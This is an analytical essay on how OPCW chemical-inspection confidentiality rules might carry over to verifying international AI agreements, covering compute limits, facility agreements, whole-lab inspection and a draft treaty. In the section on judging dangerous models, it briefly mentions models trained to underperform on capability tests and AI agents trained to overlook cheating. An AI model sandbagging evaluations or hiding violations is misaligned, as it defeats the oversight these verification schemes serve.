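The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels according to the damage a leak could do to a state, a company or the treaty.

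| Level | Likely result of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm | Routine letters between governments and the OPCW; general reports on inspections |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports; facility agreements; unpublished information about production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results; process diagrams; lists of customers and the amounts they buy |

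The examples are only a guide. A state chooses the level for any information it supplies, including its declarations, and the OPCW may not lower that level without the state's written consent. If the state sets no end date, the protection lasts indefinitely. Inspectors treat unlabeled sensitive information as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise. In Britain, the inspected company must agree to the classification of the preliminary report before the inspectors finish it.

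A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, while access depends on the need to know. Nobody at the OPCW is entitled to see confidential information merely because they are senior. Each job description specifies what the employee may see, and access to Highly Protected information requires written permission in each case. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state's territory.

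Other rules are meant to make leaks easier to trace. The OPCW records who opens each confidential file and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and each copy has a number. As far as possible, files use a code instead of the plant's name, so someone who stole one might not know which company it described.

Other governments have an unconditional right to some of this information. The OPCW routinely gives all member states the annual declarations and general reports on inspection results, however they are classified, because each state needs them to judge whether the others are complying. The treaty's detailed rules appear to narrow this for individual plants. For a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW must send any state that asks details including the owner, the address, the main activities and the name of the chemical, but it does not have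 to send the plant's capacity or yearly tonnage. A company therefore cannot hide from foreign governments that it produces thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical.

Governments that receive confidential information must protect it about as well as they protect comparable information of their own, and must explain how they do so if the OPCW asks. The OPCW largely has to trust their answers, because it has no inspectors to check how governments store the information.

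Inspection reports get more protection. Where necessary, the OPCW must rewrite the information in a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone except the inspected state. After a challenge inspection, the accusing state receives a report. The inspected state can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW must agree "wherever possible", but it makes the decision.

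Finally, every OPCW employee signs a personal secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after their employment ends. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex separately bans disclosure, with no end date, and prohibits inspectors from passing information to any state, including their own. Neither the annex nor the policy prohibits a former inspector from joining a chemical company. Ten years after leaving the OPCW, that inspector would still have a duty of silence, but the personal agreement would have expired and the OPCW would have fewer ways to enforce that duty.

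### When protection fails

Suppose a year after the inspection, a competitor starts running its reactors at the fictional company's secret temperature. The company suspects an inspector. It has no formal right to start a case at the OPCW, so it has to take its suspicion to the British government. The Director-General must investigate if the government makes a complaint, and even without one if there are good grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules.

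Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even if it was accidental and did no harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if nothing leaks. The Director-General first considers whether the evidence, if true, could support a finding against someone. If not, the case can end there. Otherwise, the Director-General may suspend the employee or cut off access to certain files during the investigation. Investigators can examine OPCW records, interview staff and consult company representatives nominated by the government. If they have not finished within three months, the Director-General should report on the delay.

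The final report states whether there was a breach and how serious it was, taking into account whether the person acted deliberately, what damage resulted and who profited. The British government would receive the full report, and other member states could ask for a version without the confidential details.

A leak may be hard to trace. The OPCW's access records might show who opened a file, but not what an inspector remembered from a control room, such as the temperature of a process. A competitor that uses the same temperature might also have found it through its own experiments.

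If the investigators do identify someone, the remedies are as follows:

| Remedy | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discipline | Punish a serving employee under staff rules; for a former one, a written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment or the loss of some financial entitlements | Punishes the person but does nothing for the company |
| Waiver of immunity | Open the way for a national court to try the inspector | Only for serious breaches that caused damage, and only if some state has jurisdiction and acts |
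| Confidentiality Commission | Mediate between governments, or between a government and the OPCW | Usually cannot impose a decision, and companies cannot bring cases |

The Director-General alone decides whether to waive immunity, and the inspector may be able to appeal. After that, member states are supposed to take legal action, but under the policy each state decides whether its own law applies. If the inspector has moved to a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can do little more than ask the Executive Council or the full conference of member states for permission to encourage that country to act.

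The Confidentiality Commission handles disputes about breaches of confidentiality. Governments nominate its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The commission first looks for a settlement that both sides can accept. If it fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. It can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two states, and only if both have agreed to this. If the British government brought a complaint against the OPCW, the commission could therefore agree with the complaint but could not issue an enforceable decision.

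A government may itself leak the information, for example by passing another country's declaration to a company at home. The policy requires that government to help the investigation and take appropriate legal action, which might mean prosecuting its own officials. The Director-General can also bring the matter to the Executive Council. A government that had leaked the information on purpose would presumably be reluctant to cooperate, and the policy includes no fixed penalty for it.

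The treaty does not require anyone to compensate the company for a breach. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The OPCW's confidentiality policy leaves compensation to each state's own law, or to separate arrangements between states and the OPCW. If the Director-General waived an inspector's immunity, the company might be able to sue the inspector, but an inspector's savings would cover little of the value of an industrial process, let alone a set of model weights. The company could instead try to claim against its own government if national law permits, as American law does in some circumstances.

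## The view that OPCW procedures can be adapted to AI companies

Supporters of this view base it on the OPCW's practice of inspecting private plants without taking their recipes. They accept that an AI company is a harder case, but think most of the chemical rules have a workable counterpart in a data centre or a developer's office. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise hold that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on developing the most advanced AI.

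### The proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an agreement, three of which put inspectors on site. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory, look for tampering and read the chips' activity logs. At an AI developer, they would review code, check that the company was carrying out the safety tests it had promised, and interview key staff about their concerns. Inspectors' access could be limited to protect trade secrets, so that they could rule out an unauthorised training run without seeing what tasks the chips were performing. The proposal borrows challenge inspections from the OPCW, but its closest precedent for visits to developers is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear plants.

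*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) follows the chemical treaty more closely. It calls for states to be able to halt very large training runs, and compares the role of computing power in dangerous AI to that of precursor chemicals in chemical weapons. States would declare their data centres and register advanced chips, much as they now declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals. Inspectors would audit the major data centres, and a state could request a challenge inspection of any facility it suspected of exceeding the limit.

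Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari would create a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly in the way it involves industry. Most of its information would come from continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and from data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add this because states tend not to accuse a violator with a powerful ally, and no state has ever used the CWC's challenge procedure. An automatic trigger would avoid that problem, but it would also produce false alarms, which could send foreign inspectors into innocent companies.

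### Who would inspect

The Uppsala researchers studied 99 verification arrangements dating from 1959 to 2015. In two-state treaties, the parties nearly always inspected each other. For larger agreements, *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found in the same data that a body created by the treaty carried out verification in 26 percent of cases and an existing outside organisation in 21 percent.

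Institutions have a larger role when one state suspects another. They ran only 21 percent of the arrangements in the data but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge checks. They also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, whose findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

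The figures show what states chose, which may not be what worked best, and one treaty can account for several of the 99 arrangements. The figures also suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on American and Chinese officials. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI developers while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

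Using international inspectors would not necessarily keep a company's information from a rival country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with challenge inspections modelled on the CWC's. The treaty's technical body would share everything it learns, including inspection results, with both the United States and China. The OPCW instead rewrites sensitive reports before other states see them, and AI companies would have good reason to insist on the same rule.

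Hiring competent inspectors would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. One answer is that much of the work, such as counting chips and comparing logs with electricity bills, requires auditing skills more than exceptional engineering ability. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and an AI inspectorate of that size might need 30 top engineers. At $1 million each, they would cost $30 million a year, a small sum for states that fear losing their independence.

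The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years' service and loses experienced people as a result. Even if an AI inspectorate paid better, the same limit would regularly force out experts who knew several companies' secrets and whose most obvious next employer was an AI company. The inspectorate would probably have to drop the limit and pay departing inspectors to stay out of the industry for a while.

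### What a company would declare

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a confidential inventory of everything in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She rates its current feasibility as low because no central body exists to demand such a report. Under the chemical model, developers would also forecast their large training runs each year and report on those completed. Like chemical firms, they would not have to declare their processes.

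This part transfers fairly well, since advanced chips are expensive, have serial numbers and sit in large buildings. But the forecast would be more sensitive than a chemical one, because a competitor could learn a developer's plans from the size and date of its next training run, and would learn little from a forecast of 500 tonnes of solvent. Declaring a range, as makers of Schedule 3 chemicals do, would reduce this problem.

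Most of the OPCW's industry inspections are at plants that make chemicals not listed in the Schedules. States declare these plants because of how much they produce. An AI agreement could similarly cover any training run above a certain number of arithmetic operations, which would address the common objection that AI has no equivalent of the Schedules because nobody can list the dangerous models in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour this approach and mention 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often use, but they concede that the number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger.

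A fixed limit on the computing used to train a model also goes out of date. The CWC's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing, the limit will permit models it was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using a broad set of capability tests, lowering it when a model matches earlier scores with less computing. Under the European Union's AI law, the European Commission can already update the computing thresholds without a full parliamentary vote.

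States might find it harder to give an international panel that power. Lowering the limit could outlaw a training run that a company had already paid for, and the company's government would suspect the panel of favouring a rival. The agreement could exempt runs already declared, but companies would then hurry to declare large runs before each revision.

### What would count as a site

Nearly everything an inspector needs at a chemical plant is on the site. An AI developer's staff, however, may write code in one city and train the model in a data centre that another company owns in a different country. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat developers and data centres as separate places to inspect. The CWC assigns duties by territory, which would work for the data centre, since the country where it stands could declare it and admit inspectors. Someone would still have to match the developer's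 records with the data centre's, perhaps by giving each large training run a number that appears in both declarations.

Inspecting a data centre could also expose the files of banks or government departments that share the building but have nothing to do with the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can watch them closely without exposing anyone else's information. This is easier for new buildings than for those already in use.

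Wasil and colleagues point out that a developer could also evade inspection by moving the work to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. Routine chemical inspections have the same weakness because they cover only declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification methods, therefore treats the search for covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared organisations.

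### Escorts and facility agreements

Government officials could escort observers at an AI company much as they do at a chemical plant, and bring a technical adviser from a government institute that tests AI models. The rule against inspectors touching equipment would also be easy to apply. The observer would ask for a record, and an employee would type the command to retrieve it.

An inspector at a chemical plant can ask for a valve to be opened and watch the liquid flow, but an observer looking at a screen in an AI company cannot tell whether the figures come from the real system or from a copy prepared for the visit. Observers would have to choose which machines to inspect, and when, without warning the company. They would also have to compare the figures with evidence from elsewhere, such as the power company's meter readings.

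A facility agreement would settle most questions of access beforehand. It could list the rooms observers may enter, the log entries they may read, the commands they may request and the tools they may bring. It could also provide for an offline computer on which observers read confidential records without taking them out of the building. Since developers change their software constantly, the agreement would have to specify kinds of facts, such as the number of chips assigned to a run, instead of particular files or screens.

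*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, which they would check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The OPCW's random selective access suits this proposal well because a data centre may have thousands of similar racks, whereas a chemical plant may have only one room that matters.

### Covering code, logs and dashboards

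Software could hide parts of a record, as a cloth hides a gauge during a chemical weapons inspection. It could also replace a file with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Observers could compare fingerprints from two visits to learn whether anyone had altered the file in between, without reading it.

| Record | What observers might see | What the company would cover | What they might still infer |
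|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Fingerprints of the files; settings for the number of chips and the length of the run | The training method and model design | How often the company changes its method |
| Job logs | Start and end times, chip serial numbers, run numbers | Data sources and training settings | The rough size of the next model |
| Dashboards, the screens on which engineers follow a run | Chips in use and electricity drawn | Error curves and test scores | When a run failed and had to restart |

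The last column matters because an observer may be able to calculate a secret number from a few harmless ones. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training text. An observer who knew that a run took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 10 trillion tokens could work out that the model had about a trillion weights. To keep that secret, the company could show observers the number of operations but would have to hide the number of tokens.

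Redaction also removes more of the evidence at an AI company than at a chemical plant. If a chemical firm blacks out half a batch record, inspectors can still measure what is in the tank. At an AI company, the blacked-out record may be the only evidence of what happened. The method therefore works best for facts that leave a physical trace, such as how many chips ran and for how long.

### Inspectors beside secret centrifuges

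Supporters can point out that inspectors worked for decades near gas centrifuges, a technology at least as sensitive as a solvent recipe. The centrifuges spin uranium to concentrate the form used in reactors and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. Their designs have great commercial value and could help a country build nuclear weapons.

At first, the owners of enrichment plants kept inspectors out. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were told they could not enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. From outside, they could not confirm that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it too far. Disputes over access delayed a standard approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). Six holders of centrifuge technology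 then negotiated with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. After two and a half years, they agreed on a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

The arrangement works because inspectors mostly need to see the pipes, not the centrifuges that contain the secrets. They look for undeclared pipes and places where someone could add or remove uranium, and they measure how enriched the uranium is. IAEA guidance recommends fixed routes that show inspectors the pipework and keep the centrifuge technology out of view. It allows covers only where restricting access to a location would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed.

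In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) takes this as evidence that states will accept inspectors near secrets if the precautions are good enough. He quotes a 1998 IAEA report stating that no leak of inspection information had been substantiated since 1970, and that no inspected government had complained of one. However, the IAEA was judging its own record, and a well-hidden leak would not appear in that record.

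The best-known theft of centrifuge secrets involved an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972 and visited the Almelo plant within a week. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he had no official clearance for the plant but visited many times with his employers' consent. The case suggests that a company worried about foreign observers should worry at least as much about its own staff and contractors. It is weak evidence about the risk from inspectors, because inspectors did not yet have regular access to the centrifuge halls.

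The industry remained somewhat uneasy. In 2009 Urenco, which runs the Almelo plant, brought together 77 operators, inspectors, officials and researchers. Friend reports in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* that they agreed having inspectors on site was invaluable. But some feared leaks because IAEA staff, unlike the companies' own employees, had no security clearance, and many opposed sending monitoring data off site.

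An AI agreement could copy this arrangement if observers' questions were about hardware, the equivalent of a chemical plant's pipes. Observers can check the number of chips, how they are connected and how much electricity they use without seeing the code. The arrangement would be less useful if observers had to know what the code did.

### Checking a training run

Suppose two states agree that no company may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. A fictional developer declares that it trained one on 20,000 chips for 50 days. Each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 50 days is 4.32 million seconds. The largest possible total is therefore:

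20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 4,320,000 = 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Even if every chip had worked at full speed throughout, the run would have stayed about 14 percent under the limit. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a company that keeps them busier than its competitors do has a valuable secret. The observer can confirm that the run stayed under the limit without learning that secret, using the type and number of chips, the dates, and evidence that no other chips contributed.

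On the visit, the observer checks serial numbers at randomly chosen racks and follows the network cables to see whether the 20,000 chips connect to any others. An employee then shows the observer the job log, with everything covered except times, run numbers and chip numbers. The observer compares the log with the electricity records without ever seeing the training method.

However, many chips work about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. The largest possible total would then be 1.73 × 10<sup>26</sup>, well over the limit, so the developer might have to reveal which precision it used. The states could avoid this by agreeing to count less precise operations at a lower rate.

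The check is harder if a developer used 40,000 chips for 50 days and claims that they ran at 40 percent of full speed. The largest possible total is again 1.73 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but the claimed speed would make the real total 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The observer then has to verify that speed, which is secret. Electricity use gives an estimate, but Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

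Another option is to repeat a small part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model during training. The observer picks one of the 1,200 hours at random, and the developer's code repeats that hour on an isolated set of machines that both sides have examined. The machines report only how many operations the hour required and whether the result was close enough to the next saved copy. No outsider reads the code or takes the weights away. Both sides would have to trust the machines, though, and the developer would lose the use of some expensive chips during the check.

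Cryptography might eventually make repeating the calculation unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, earlier work on such proofs for AI did not hide the model's architecture, which developers often consider highly sensitive.

The observer should also check that the run started with an untrained model, because a developer could stay under the limit by continuing to train a model it had secretly begun training elsewhere. This corresponds to checking the opening stock in a material balance. An untrained model guesses almost evenly among all possible tokens. If there are 100,000 of them, its error on the standard measure is about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. The developer could reveal only the first entry in the error log, and an entry of 3 would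 show that the model had already been trained. The observer could guard against a false entry by asking for the first hour of training to be repeated.

These checks would not reveal whether the company had done a separate run in another building or used training text from a larger undeclared model. Ruling out a second run in the same building would require an account of everything the chips did, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls compute accounting.

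### Judging whether a model is dangerous

If an agreement limits computing, observers can count how much a company uses. An agreement might instead ban models that can, for example, help someone design a biological weapon, and observers would then have to judge what a model can do. Chemical inspectors also use judgement, for example when they consider whether a plant's guards and gas detectors fit its declared product, but they have a much clearer idea of what a weapons plant looks like.

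Supporters could propose that states agree on a test and a pass mark in advance, so that observers have to use less judgement. Observers would watch company staff run the test, but the only result they would see is the score. This resembles the OPCW's blinded mode, in which chemists see only matches with the list of relevant chemicals. The states would decide what a high score meant, so the observers would only have to report whether the company had run the test properly.

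The company would have to be kept from seeing the questions beforehand, because it might train the model to fail them. The host government might not want foreign observers to see them either, because a good test of weapons knowledge would itself contain such knowledge. Even if the questions stayed secret, the company could train the model to perform badly whenever it appeared to be taking such a test. To rule this out, observers would probably need to examine how the company had trained the model, which is the information that limited access was supposed to protect.

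## The view that observers need much wider access

Checks on chips and electricity can show how much computing a company used, but a worried rival would probably also want to know what it was used for. The rival might ask whether AI systems are designing their own successors, or whether the company has a powerful model it uses only internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that secret internal models are harder to monitor than released ones. The evidence is scattered through code, experiment logs and staff conversations, and an escorted visitor with a fixed list of questions could easily miss it. Some researchers therefore want observers to see almost everything.

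### Questions fixed in advance

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, ran into this problem while preparing a report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of its evaluators describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. Each question had to have an obvious link to the risk of models escaping human control. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, because it already worried about that. It could not ask a company to describe its training in detail, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. Company lawyers then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about doors that might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

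METR depended on the companies' goodwill. A treaty could give observers firmer rights, but a mandate as narrow as the OPCW's would limit them in a similar way. Such a narrow mandate is tolerable at a thiodiglycol plant, where chemists know which pipes and records matter. Nobody understands AI development well enough to list what observers would need to see.

### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose the most open form of inspection, which they call "whole-lab inspection". The two, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote shortly after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that the US and China could monitor a slowdown by sending human inspectors.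 This is their reply to the common objection that a slowdown agreed with China would have to wait years for monitoring technology that protects secrets and that a hostile state cannot fool.

American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading developers in both countries. They would work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to the companies' code, work logs, internal communications and records of chip activity. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's chief information security officer can see, though the inspectors could not operate anything.

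Much of the data inspectors would need already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Since no team could read it all, inspectors might have AI agents search for possible violations and then examine the results themselves. If the company supplied the agents, it could train them to overlook evidence of cheating, so inspectors would presumably insist on outside agents, which would need access to all the company's secrets.

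With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. To stop AI systems from improving AI on their own, inspectors could start with the jobs using the most computing and check whether any were research into better models. They could limit how long agents work without supervision and forbid agents to start training runs. They could also check post-training, when developers teach a model particular skills after its initial training. An agreement might allow training in medical diagnosis but restrict training in coding. The two could use the same number of operations, but an inspector who read the training data could tell them apart.

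The proposal does little to limit leaks. Read-only access prevents an inspector from sabotaging a training run, but an inspector can steal a secret just by reading it. Choussat and Khoja do not propose anything like the OPCW's secrecy agreements, numbered copies or rules about what leaves the site. They accept that the companies would become transparent to auditors from a competing country, but argue that this would change little. In their view, staff already move between companies, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal chat channels, and a determined state could bribe employees or hack a company's network.

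Even if companies leak this badly, inspectors would probably learn more than spies do, because they have to see nearly everything to confirm that nothing forbidden is happening. A spy can succeed by stealing one good idea. If espionage gave each government as complete a picture as inspections would, neither would need inspectors.

Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one, whereas an observer who reads a developer's code may well learn how to train a better model.

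Inspectors could watch only the companies they knew about. To find hidden projects, the two states would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing power that companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use. A reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong objected that a classified site would remain closed, because security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that a state needs to know only where its rival's chips are, since the rival's refusal to explain their use would justify sabotage. Choussat and Khoja similarly suggest that if a country withdrew access, its rival could restrict its chip supply or corrupt its training data. Their plan therefore relies partly on threats, which is risky for an agreement meant to prevent conflict.

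### Auditors in selected organisations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, along with research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either country could refuse.

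Before such a run, the treaty's technical body would receive all training code and data. Its staff would read sensitive material under supervision, a system would log their access, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. These precautions resemble the OPCW's and go well beyond those in whole-lab inspection.

The United States and China would also supply embedded auditors to selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. Officials from the two countries would interview researchers too, and each researcher's own government could oversee the interview. The MIRI researchers think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

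Article IX of a version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead draw the auditors from a new international agency. A company might prefer that, since an agency employee could owe secrecy to the agency, whereas a Chinese official's first duty would be to China.

The MIRI draft is less clear about what happens to the information once it is collected. One clause requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but another forbids it to withhold anything from the United States or China. For monitored runs, the body can also demand copies of the model, including the finished version. Under a later article, no state will gain access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. These clauses seem to conflict. Either model weights are an exception to the rule against withholding information, or the rival government receives them.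 A company would want to know which before it let anyone in.

Each challenge inspection under the draft would need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The CWC does not allow a suspected state to do this. The version on the book's website requires only a majority in *Article X*, which would remove this veto if the council had enough other members.

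The MIRI researchers acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They accept both drawbacks because they consider a race to superhuman AI far more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is small would have little reason to accept them.

### Publishing the research

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes further, proposing to make nearly all AI research public, including the algorithms, code and documentation of every leading project. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. No country would gain an advantage from its inspectors' knowledge, because everyone would have the same information. Engineers at competing companies, who are probably best able to recognize violations, could look for them themselves.

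The METR evaluator likes this idea but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. Companies would be certain to lose from it, whereas they would only risk a loss by admitting inspectors.

### How the terms differ from the OPCW's

| Term | OPCW at a commercial plant | Whole-lab inspection | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Employees of an international body | American and Chinese inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors and auditors, and staff of a technical body |
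| Duration | At most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, 24 hours in the lower categories | No stated limit; inspectors work alongside staff | Continuous checks of large chip clusters; embedded auditors in selected organisations |
| Records | Those relevant to the declaration | Code, work logs, communications and chip records | All code and data for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
| Staff interviews | A government representative is present and may object | Inspectors may question employees; no stated role for an escort | The researcher's government may oversee them |
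| Who decides what is relevant | Inspectors within their mandate, after discussion with the host | In practice, the inspectors | The technical body, which can refuse a training run if it sees too little |

The last row probably matters most to a company. An OPCW inspector has to justify a request for a record before seeing it, whereas a whole-lab inspector would search first and judge relevance later. A whole-lab inspector could therefore find something nobody had thought to ask about, as METR wanted to do, but would also read a lot that had nothing to do with the agreement.

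Private interviews would help employees who wanted to report a violation. But a Chinese engineer who spent an hour alone with an American inspector might get into trouble afterwards, whatever they had discussed. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to people who report violations and cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them.

### Resident inspectors at destruction sites

The treaty's Verification Annex gives inspectors access to chemical weapons destruction plants throughout the active phase of destruction. The OPCW kept teams at these plants for long periods while the plants were operating, but it has never done this at commercial plants.

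At a destruction plant, inspectors had to watch continuously, because any shell that disappeared while nobody was looking could still be used as a weapon. The plant's operators also had little to hide. The government had already declared its weapons and agreed to give them up, and the plant existed only to destroy them and faced no commercial competition. The inspectors would leave when the weapons were gone, whereas a solvent factory may operate for decades, and its owner has to compete throughout.

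An AI developer combines the difficulties of both sites, since it could break the rules at any hour and needs to keep secrets to compete. The OPCW's experience shows that an international body can staff a sensitive site for years, but not that a company could remain competitive while foreign inspectors read its records every day.

The closest AI equivalent to a destruction plant would be a data centre that states had agreed to shut down. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and the chips must be continually monitored, by inspectors or other approved methods, to confirm that they stay off. A resident inspector at such a data centre would learn almost nothing of commercial value.

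The MIRI researchers also cite American businesses that have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. But these inspectors work for the companies' own government. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic has promised evaluators desks and access badges. Those evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. The Soviet inspectors in Utah were foreign officials, but the missile treaty did not let them inside the plant.

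### Whether restraint makes secrets less valuable

Supporters of wide access can also argue that leaks would matter less during a slowdown. An algorithmic secret is valuable mainly because it helps its owner build a better model sooner, so a stolen method is less useful if both countries have agreed not to build better models.

This argument works if both sides are restrained and each can see which methods the other uses. Suppose a Chinese inspector at an American developer memorizes a method that needs a third of the usual computing. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations may use only methods on an approved list, and American inspectors in China would check the code before approving a run. They would notice if a Chinese company used the stolen method in a large declared run. Plan A, the US–China agreement at the centre of the AI 2040 proposals, might offer similar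 protection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it would put all AI chips in data centres that both countries audit.

If the agreement limited only the number of operations, the stolen method would still be very useful. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce a model as good as one that previously needed 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the chip records would show that the company had obeyed the limit.

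Leaked methods could also make the agreement harder to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored and calculates that such a group would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With a method three times as efficient, the group could train an equally capable model in about eight months. The MIRI researchers cite a historical rate of threefold improvement each year, and two years of progress at that rate would cut the time to less than three months.

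The argument is weakest if the agreement ends. In normal competition, secrets quickly go out of date because researchers keep finding better methods. A ban on research would slow this process, so a method an inspector learned in the first year might still be among the best in the tenth. If the agreement then collapsed, the rival could use the method immediately.

Under Plan A, the two countries would respond to such a collapse by destroying the computing capacity added since the deal, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This might restore the earlier balance in chips, but the inspectors would still remember what they had read. Since both countries would have sent inspectors, each would know many of the other's methods, and they would be more evenly matched when they restarted. That would help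 the country that had been behind and hurt the leader.

How much the leader would lose depends on what a lead is worth. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States and China could plausibly both want advance warning of each other's large training runs if, among other things, neither expects a small temporary lead to bring a lasting monopoly. It also acknowledges that a large enough lead might be decisive. In that case, each government would have a strong motive to use its inspectors to collect the other's methods for use after the agreement ended. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly argues that under Plan A the two sides would still have to trust each other not to use inspections for intelligence, and that verification cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as power shifts.

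A slowdown would also do little to protect a company from commercial rivals. The MIRI draft would let companies keep selling access to existing models. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year running its models for customers and finds a way to cut that by 20 percent. If an inspector passed the method to a competitor of the same size, the competitor would also save $400 million a year and could lower its prices. Using the method to serve customers would not be a forbidden training run, so inspectors on the other side might have no reason to report it. A slowdown could even make such secrets more valuable, because companies unable to compete by training better models would have to compete more on price.

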